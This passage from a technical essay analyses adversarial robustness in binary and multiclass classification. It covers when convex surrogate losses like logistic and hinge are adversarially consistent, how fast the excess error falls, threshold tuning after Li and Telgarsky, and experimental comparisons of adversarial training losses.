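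For the two Gaussians, the equation gives t = 0 unless ε = 1. The mirrored equation also gives 0, but a boundary there with +1 on the left locally maximizes the risk. This leaves three candidates: the threshold at 0 with +1 on the right, and the two constant classifiers. The threshold's risk is Φ(ε − 1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and each constant classifier's risk is 1/2.

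| ε | Risk of threshold at 0 | Risk of each constant classifier | Unique up to degeneracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.460 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 1.2 | 0.579 | 0.5 | no |

This agrees with Frank, who reports that the adversarial Bayes classifier for two equally likely Gaussians with equal variances is unique exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means.

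We can confirm the value at ε = 0.5 with an attack that moves every −1 input right by 0.5 and every +1 input left by 0.5. The attacked classes are centred at −0.5 and 0.5, and no classifier has an error rate below Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.309 on them. The threshold at 0 attains this error rate against the worst-case adversary, so both the attack and the threshold are optimal. After the attack, η*(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which equals 1/2 only at x = 0, so ties have probability 0.

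We can use the same attack to find the best function for the logistic loss. The score that minimizes the logistic risk on the attacked data is log(η*/(1 − η*)), which equals x. Because f(x) = x is increasing, moving +1 inputs left and −1 inputs right by 0.5 is also the most damaging attack on it, so f minimizes the adversarial logistic risk. Without an adversary, the minimizer is f(x) = 2x. For ε between 0 and 1, it is f(x) = 2(1 − ε)x, which becomes flatter as ε approaches 1.

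At ε = 1.2, the adversary can move both class centres to 0. The attacked classes are then identical, so η* = 1/2 everywhere and no classifier has risk below 1/2. Both constant classifiers attain 1/2, one by misclassifying every +1 example and the other by misclassifying every −1 example, so uniqueness fails.

One failing sequence f_n alternates between 1/n and −1/n on consecutive intervals of length 0.5. Every ball has length 2.4, so it contains scores of both signs. The adversarial surrogate risk is therefore φ(−1/n), which tends to the lowest possible risk, φ(0), but the adversarial classification risk is 1 for every n. The same construction works for the squared loss, which Frank's theorem doesn't cover.

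This failure is less serious than the one with uniform classes. At ε = 1.2, the best classifier ignores the input, so no useful classifier exists.

The failure also depends on the classes being exactly balanced. If the label +1 has probability 0.6, the attack that moves both centres to 0 gives η* = 0.6 everywhere. For ε < 1, η* again equals 1/2 at only one point. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses are therefore adversarially consistent for this distribution at every ε.

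Frank also shows that uniqueness holds at every ε for two equally likely Gaussians with the same mean and different variances. An attack of bounded size cannot make these classes coincide, because that would require moving inputs in the tails arbitrarily far.

### How fast the adversarial error falls

Even where a convex loss is consistent, the error can fall slowly. Frank bounds the excess adversarial error in terms of the excess adversarial surrogate risk, again written r, for losses that never increase and tend to 0, such as the hinge, logistic and exponential losses.

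The rate is linear if η* stays away from 1/2. More precisely, suppose that some optimal attack for φ gives |η* − 1/2| ≥ κ with probability 1, for some κ > 0. Without an adversary, this is Massart's noise condition; here it applies to the attacked data. Then

excess adversarial error ≤ 2.62 r/(φ(0) − C*(1/2 − κ))

where 2.62 is (3 + √5)/2, rounded. Frank notes that this constant may not be the best possible.

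Adding label noise to the uniform classes shows how large the bound can be. Suppose inputs on the right have label +1 with probability 3/4 and inputs on the left with probability 1/4. For ε up to 0.1, the adversary gains nothing by moving inputs, so κ = 1/4. The excess error is then at most 5.2r for the hinge loss and about 20r for the logistic and exponential losses. With κ = 0.05, these factors would be 26 and about 520.

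Massart's condition on the original data is not enough for a convex loss to work. The noiseless uniform classes satisfy it with κ = 1/2, the largest possible value, yet at ε = 0.2 the attack creates ties and every convex loss fails. According to Frank, it is an open question which assumptions on the original data guarantee that the condition holds after the attack.

If η* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 but ties still have probability 0, as in the Gaussian example, Frank's general bound applies. It depends on how much of the attacked data is nearly tied. Let H(z) be the probability that |η* − 1/2| ≤ z, replaced by the smallest concave function above it if it isn't concave. Let s be r/6 for the hinge loss and about √(r/3) for the logistic and exponential losses. For small r,

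excess adversarial error ≤ 6s + 6√(2e H(s) log(1/(2H(s))))

For the Gaussians at ε = 0.5, H(z) is at most 2.82z. The bound is then of order √r for the hinge loss and r^(1/4) for the logistic and exponential losses, apart from logarithmic factors. The constants are so large that an excess hinge risk of 0.000001 only guarantees an excess error of at most 0.036, and the same excess exponential risk gives no guarantee. As ε approaches 1, the attacked classes move closer together, more of the data is nearly tied, and the bound gets worse until it fails at ε = 1.

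| Attacked data | Hinge | Logistic and exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Some classifier has adversarial risk 0 | r | 1.44r and r |
| η* at least 1/4 away from 1/2 | 5.2r | about 20r |
| Gaussian example, ε = 0.5 | order √r, up to logs | order r^(1/4), up to logs |
| Ties in every optimal attack (data with a density) | no bound tending to 0 | no bound tending to 0 |

Is the square root for the hinge loss only a weakness of the proof? A direct calculation shows that it isn't. At ε = 0.5, let f be 1 for x > w and −1 for x < −w. Between −w and w, give it tiny scores with the wrong signs, positive to the left of 0 and negative to the right. As these scores shrink to 0, the excess risks approach the following values:

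| w | Excess adversarial hinge risk | Excess adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 0.000018 | 0.0035 |

Making w ten times smaller divides the surrogate excess by 100 but the error excess only by 10. So the hinge loss's rate on these Gaussian data can be no better than a square root, whereas without an adversary its rate is always linear.

For the logistic and exponential losses, a similar construction with the minimizing scores outside the strip gives an excess error of order r^(1/3). The rate for these losses is therefore between r^(1/3) and Frank's r^(1/4), ignoring logarithms. Frank leaves open whether the bounds are optimal.

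### Are the bad distributions atypical?

Frank calls the situations in which convex losses fail "rather atypical". The theorem doesn't establish this, because it gives an exact condition but not how often real data meet it.

For data on a line with continuous densities, uniqueness can fail in two ways. A whole interval of thresholds can be optimal, which requires p₁(t + ε) = p₀(t − ε) throughout the interval, or two quite different classifiers can both attain the lowest risk. As ε varies, the risks of two such classifiers usually cross at isolated values, unless a symmetry keeps them equal, as it does for the balanced Gaussians above ε = 1. This fits Frank's observation that uniqueness often fails at only a few values of ε when the classes have different probabilities. Frank lists a fuller explanation of this pattern as an open problem.

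A small change in the class probabilities can also break an exact tie. If the uniform classes have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 1/2 each, η* in the tied region changes to 0.49 or 0.51, and the hinge, logistic and exponential losses become adversarially consistent for the distribution.

But unequal class probabilities don't guarantee uniqueness. Suppose we keep both densities at 1/2 but lengthen the −1 interval to run from −1.3 to −0.1 and shorten the +1 interval to run from 0.1 to 0.9. The classes now have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and uniqueness still fails at every ε between 0.1 and 0.5, because only the densities near the boundary matter. Frank also reports a distribution on which uniqueness fails for every ε > 0, even though the best classifier without an adversary is unique. Nobody has proved a general result that uniqueness holds for small ε whenever the data are sufficiently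 regular.

Even less is known in higher dimensions, where some distributions have no adversarial Bayes classifier with a boundary regular enough for the method of comparing candidates, and Frank knows of no general method to replace it. With more than two classes, the right notion of uniqueness is unsettled. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) points out that even the cross-entropy loss, the multiclass form of the logistic loss, may have several minimizers, because the adversarial risk doesn't depend on the classifier's values further than ε from the data.

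Near-ties matter more in practice than exact ties because they survive small changes to the distribution. As with the nearly balanced coin flips, the surrogate risk must be extremely close to its minimum before it guarantees anything about the adversarial classification risk. On the uniform classes with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 at ε = 0.2, the functions f_n still have an adversarial classification risk of 0.2, while the lowest achievable is 0.098, but for large n their adversarial hinge risk is only about 0.004 above its minimum. If we also change the scores −1 and 1 outside the tied region to −n and n, which doesn't change any predictions, their adversarial logistic risk is only about 0.00004 above its minimum for large n.

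Exact ties can also arise in a finite training set, because it has no density and its inputs usually have equal weight. If two training inputs with opposite labels are at most 2ε apart and far from all the others, the adversary can move both to the same point and create a tie, as in the equal-weight two-point example. Each such pair adds only a little to the average training error. If all training inputs with opposite labels are more than 2ε apart, no attack can create a tie, and the guarantee for perfectly robust classifiers applies to the training error.

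## Should adversarial training stop using the logistic loss?

Most training routines use the cross-entropy loss, according to *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*. With two classes, this is the logistic loss, as *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (2023) shows by changing the labels from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1. The theorem therefore applies to the usual loss. But it is about every minimizing sequence over all measurable functions, with the decision threshold fixed at 0, and adversarial training need not match any of these assumptions.

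Gradient descent produces one sequence, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that sequence is bad. Training may also stop far from the minimum. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) compared robustly trained networks with the lowest adversarial cross-entropy any classifier could reach on the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, a large network came close to that minimum, with a loss of 0.42. The gap was far larger on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, even for moderate perturbations. A network that far from the minimum can have a high adversarial error whether or not its loss is consistent.

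Restricting the class of functions helps less than one might hope, since the linear functions x/n already fail on the two-point example. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, proved that convex losses fail the one-point test for generalized linear models and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Zhong showed that, for such classes, any bound on the excess adversarial error must be at least 1/2, even when the excess surrogate risk is 0. (Both count a score of 0 as an error for both labels, which makes convex losses look worse than they do here.)

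The threshold is the easiest of the three to change, because that requires no retraining.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose we predict +1 when f(x) > t, and −1 otherwise. In the equal-weight two-point example with ε = 1.5, the functions f_n(x) = sign(x)/n have an adversarial classification risk of 1 at t = 0. At t = 0.1, no score exceeds the threshold once n is at least 10, so the classifier predicts −1 everywhere and its risk drops to 1/2, the lowest possible.

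A small shift doesn't always produce a constant classifier. For the two uniform classes at ε = 0.2, the failing functions had scores −1, 1/n, −1/n and 1 on successive intervals. With t = 0.1 and n at least 10, only inputs above 0.1 get the label +1. The adversarial classification risk falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the lowest possible, and the classifier still makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs.

It might seem that we could always use 0.1. But a minimizing sequence can also have scores that straddle 0.1. The following sequences all minimize the adversarial surrogate risk on the inputs −1 and +1 at ε = 1.5, and the table gives their adversarial classification risk for large n:

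| Probability of the input +1 | Loss | Scores | Risk at t = 0 | Risk at t = 0.1 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Logistic | sign(x)/n | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Hinge | 0.1 + sign(x)/n | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.525 | Logistic | 0.1 + sign(x)/n | 0.475 | 1 | 0.475 |

For the hinge loss, every score from −1 to 1 is optimal when the two labels are equally likely, so the threshold 0.1 can fail on the original data. For the logistic loss, the same threshold fails when the label probability after the attack is about 0.525, because the minimizing score is then 0.1.

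A fixed non-zero threshold can cause errors even without an adversary. At η = 0.51, the best logistic score is 0.04, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the classifier predicts the less likely label.

### Why some threshold works

In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, Li and Telgarsky (2023) proved that a function with nearly minimal adversarial surrogate risk also has nearly minimal adversarial classification risk at its best threshold. They did this by writing the surrogate risk as an integral of classification risks over all thresholds.

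The hinge loss shows the idea most simply. Suppose all scores lie between −1 and 1. If an input has label +1 and the lowest score in its ball is a, its worst hinge loss is 1 − a. This is the length of the interval from a to 1, which contains exactly the thresholds in this range at which the adversary can force an error. For an input with label −1 and highest score b, the worst loss is 1 + b, the length of the interval from −1 to b. Averaging over the data gives

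adversarial hinge risk of f = integral, for t from −1 to 1, of the adversarial classification risk at threshold t

The lowest adversarial hinge risk is twice the lowest adversarial classification risk. So if f has excess hinge risk r, its average excess error over these thresholds is r/2, and at least one of them has excess error of at most r/2. Scores outside the range only add to the hinge risk.

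In the equal-weight example, f_n has adversarial classification risk 1 for thresholds between −1/n and 1/n and 1/2 for the rest. Integrating this risk over the thresholds gives 1 + 1/n, exactly the adversarial hinge risk. The thresholds with risk 1 raise the surrogate risk only in proportion to the length of their interval. As n grows, this interval shrinks towards the single point 0, which is the threshold we fixed in advance.

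With the logistic loss, the errors on the two labels have different weights in the integral. At t = 1, an error on the label +1 has weight 0.27 and an error on the label −1 has weight 0.73. The weights are nearly equal only close to 0, so we need a threshold near 0 but outside the bad interval. This costs a square root. For the logistic loss, Li and Telgarsky's bound is

excess adversarial error at the best threshold ≤ 1.22 √r

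where r is the excess adversarial logistic risk and 1.22 is √6/2, rounded. An excess risk of 0.0001 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.012, while an excess risk of 0.1 guarantees only 0.39. The theorem allows noisy labels and quite general perturbation sets. It assumes a convex, nonincreasing loss with a continuous derivative, which leaves out the hinge loss, but the integral above covers that case.

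Li and Telgarsky use a two-point example to show that no such bound holds at threshold 0, so they agree with Meunier and colleagues about the mathematics. But they disagree with earlier papers that recommend giving up convex losses, and argue that these losses remain appropriate if we choose the threshold well.

### Choosing the threshold

The theorem guarantees that a good threshold exists, but we still have to find it. One way is to set aside some examples before training. After training, we record the lowest score in the ball around each held-out example with label +1, and the highest score in the ball around each one with label −1. At threshold t, the estimated adversarial error is the fraction of held-out examples for which

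- the label is +1 and the lowest score is at most t, or
- the label is −1 and the highest score is above t.

We need to attack each example only once to compare all thresholds. Because we are fitting only one number, the threshold, we can use N held-out examples to estimate the adversarial error at every threshold to within order 1/√N.

Ordinary error rate would be the wrong criterion for choosing the threshold t. In the equal-weight example, f_n has an ordinary error rate of 0 at t = 0 and 1/2 at t = 0.1, so we would choose t = 0, where the adversary always succeeds. Adversarial error on the training examples is also a poor guide, because it can keep falling while adversarial error on new examples rises, which is called robust overfitting.

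The weakness of this procedure is that the attack may miss the lowest score in a ball, which can make a bad threshold look safe. Li and Telgarsky know of no efficient algorithm that always finds the worst perturbation.

### Shallow networks and early stopping

Choosing a threshold is guaranteed to help only if training brings the surrogate risk close to its minimum. Li and Telgarsky prove that training can do this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and the logistic loss.

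In this setting, gradient descent changes only the hidden layer and leaves the output weights fixed. Each step finds the exact worst point in the ball around every training example, then lowers the loss at those points. Training stops once the weights have moved a set distance from their random starting values, and the final model is the one with the lowest adversarial training risk up to then.

The proof compares the trained network with a good reference network close to the starting point. An optimization bound shows that gradient descent does almost as well as the reference on the training data. A generalization bound shows that the training and test risks are close for all networks within a set distance of the starting point. Early stopping keeps the trained network within that distance.

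One version of the result uses n training examples, a hidden layer of about √n units, and n training steps. As n grows, the adversarial logistic risk converges with probability 1 to the lowest value any measurable function can achieve. The trained networks are therefore a minimizing sequence, and with the best thresholds their adversarial classification risk also converges to its minimum. Neither this result nor the inconsistency theorem determines whether the same holds at threshold 0.

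This setting differs from practice in several ways. The weights stay close to their starting values, so training probably stops much earlier than is needed to avoid robust overfitting. The generalization bound also gets worse as the network gets wider, although wider networks were more robust in experiments that Li and Telgarsky cite. Finally, the proof assumes an exact attack, whereas real attacks are approximate.

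### When the attack misses an error

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, raise a different objection. Adversarial training usually looks for the perturbation with the highest surrogate loss, but with three or more classes, this perturbation may leave the prediction correct even when another would cause an error.

Here is a three-class version of their example. The first class is correct, and the adversary can choose between two perturbations:

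| | Predicted probabilities | Cross-entropy loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.343, 0.323, 0.333 | 1.07 | correct |
| B | 0.49, 0.51, 0 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attack that maximizes the cross-entropy chooses A and misses the error. Robey and colleagues instead maximize the largest difference between the score of a wrong class and the score of the correct class. This difference can be positive only if some perturbation causes an error. The learner still minimizes the cross-entropy, so they object to what the attacker maximizes, not to training with a convex loss.

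The problem can't arise with two classes and a decreasing margin loss. The highest loss in a ball then occurs at the point with the lowest margin, a fact that Awasthi and colleagues use in their analysis. If f misclassifies any point in the ball, it also misclassifies the one with the lowest margin. The squared loss is not decreasing, so it can mislead the attacker even with two classes. If the margins in a ball run from −0.1 to 3, the squared loss is 1.21 at the misclassified point with margin −0.1 and 4 at the correctly classified point with margin 3.

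The two objections therefore concern different steps. In the counterexamples to consistency, the attack finds the errors, but the loss at these errors is barely above φ(0). Changing the attacker's objective doesn't restore consistency. With two classes, the method of Robey and colleagues finds the same worst points and minimizes the same adversarial logistic risk, so it is also inconsistent.

The attacker's objective can still affect how easily the attack finds the worst point. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, reflect the surrogate loss about the origin, so that the attacker maximizes −φ(−α). With two classes, the reflected loss has the same maximizer as the logistic loss. But at a margin of 5, the slope of the logistic loss is only about −0.007, while the reflected loss has a slope of about −0.993, so gradient steps don't stall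 on confident predictions. Mianjy and Arora prove that the attack converges with the reflected loss.

### Comparisons in trained networks

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the maximum change to each colour value, and tested them with a ten-step gradient attack. With standard adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 46.74% at the best checkpoint and 39.90% at the last. With their own method, it was 45.67% and 45.39%. The new attack seems to prevent robust overfitting, but it doesn't improve the best checkpoint. Since both methods train on cross-entropy, the comparison can't show an effect of consistency. (For the last standard checkpoint, the same table gives a higher accuracy, 42.62%, against a supposedly stronger attack, so small differences deserve caution.)

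Other experiments change the training loss. In *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Awasthi, Mao and colleagues compare a new family of smooth adversarial losses with TRADES at a radius of 8/255. TRADES is a popular method that adds a penalty for changes in the network's output within the ball to the ordinary cross-entropy. They report better accuracy with the new losses, both with and without an attack, and prove that TRADES in general lacks the consistency property that their losses have. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves a similar guarantee for another family and compares it with TRADES.

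These results are encouraging for the new losses, but we can't attribute the gains to consistency. The new losses also differ from TRADES in shape, smoothness and regularization, and any of these differences could affect a network after a finite amount of training. In addition, the theorem is about the adversarial logistic risk, which is not what TRADES minimizes.

More recently, *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) trained networks without adversarial training, using cross-entropy and several alternatives on unaltered images, then attacked them with a single gradient step of up to 8/255. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, an alternative called GCE was the most robust, followed by SDIV with an accuracy of 80.63%. None of the losses gave real resistance on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. The experiment shows that changing the loss alone is no substitute for adversarial training, but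 not which loss works best within it.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of consistency. A better test would use two versions of the capped hinge loss, one with K = 1.9 and one with K = 2.1, on the same two-class task with the same network and attack. The two losses are identical at every margin above −0.9, but only the first is consistent. Plotting the adversarial error against the threshold would also help. If the error is high at 0 and drops sharply on either side, the network is producing the tiny scores of mixed sign that appear in the counterexamples.

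### Replace the loss or keep it?

The best argument for replacing the logistic loss is that some non-convex losses come with a much stronger guarantee. The ρ-margin loss is never below the classification error, and its lowest adversarial risk equals the lowest adversarial classification risk. To reach the latter, we can use scores of ρ and −ρ with the labels of an adversarial Bayes classifier. Subtracting the two lowest values gives

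excess adversarial error ≤ excess adversarial ρ-margin risk

This holds at threshold 0 for every distribution. If the excess ρ-margin risk is 0.01, the excess error is at most 0.01. For the logistic loss, the same excess risk guarantees only that the excess error is at most 0.12, and only at the best threshold. Frank and Niles-Weed proved a linear bound for the ρ-margin loss, and Frank later extended such bounds to all adversarially consistent losses.

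But a small excess risk is only useful if training can reach it. The ρ-margin loss is flat at negative margins, so an example often contributes no gradient if the adversary can make the network misclassify it. The shifted sigmoid loss is nearly flat at very negative margins. With a shift of 1, its slope at a margin of −5 is about −0.0025, compared with −0.993 for the logistic loss. Early in adversarial training, when attacks succeed on many examples, these small or zero gradients could prevent a network from learning.

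Alternatives to cross-entropy can fail in practice too. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* fine-tuned models on two text data sets without an adversary, and four of the alternatives failed to learn a non-trivial predictor on at least one data set. The theoretical advantage of non-convex losses also shrinks for restricted function classes. Awasthi and colleagues showed that many losses that pass the one-point test for such a class are still not consistent for it without assumptions on the data.

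The logistic loss also gives scores that we can convert into label probabilities, and Frank proved that it is consistent at threshold 0 for data with a density when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. For two classes, it therefore makes sense to keep the logistic loss at first and tune the threshold on held-out data, which takes much less computation than retraining. If the adversarial error stays well above the lowest possible value even at the best threshold, Li and Telgarsky's bound implies that the logistic risk has not reached its minimum. An excess error of 0.1, for example, requires an excess logistic risk of at least 0.0067. Better optimization, more data or a larger network might then reduce the error without a change of loss. But 0.0067 is small, and if training can't get the excess risk below it, a consistent loss with a linear bound is worth trying.
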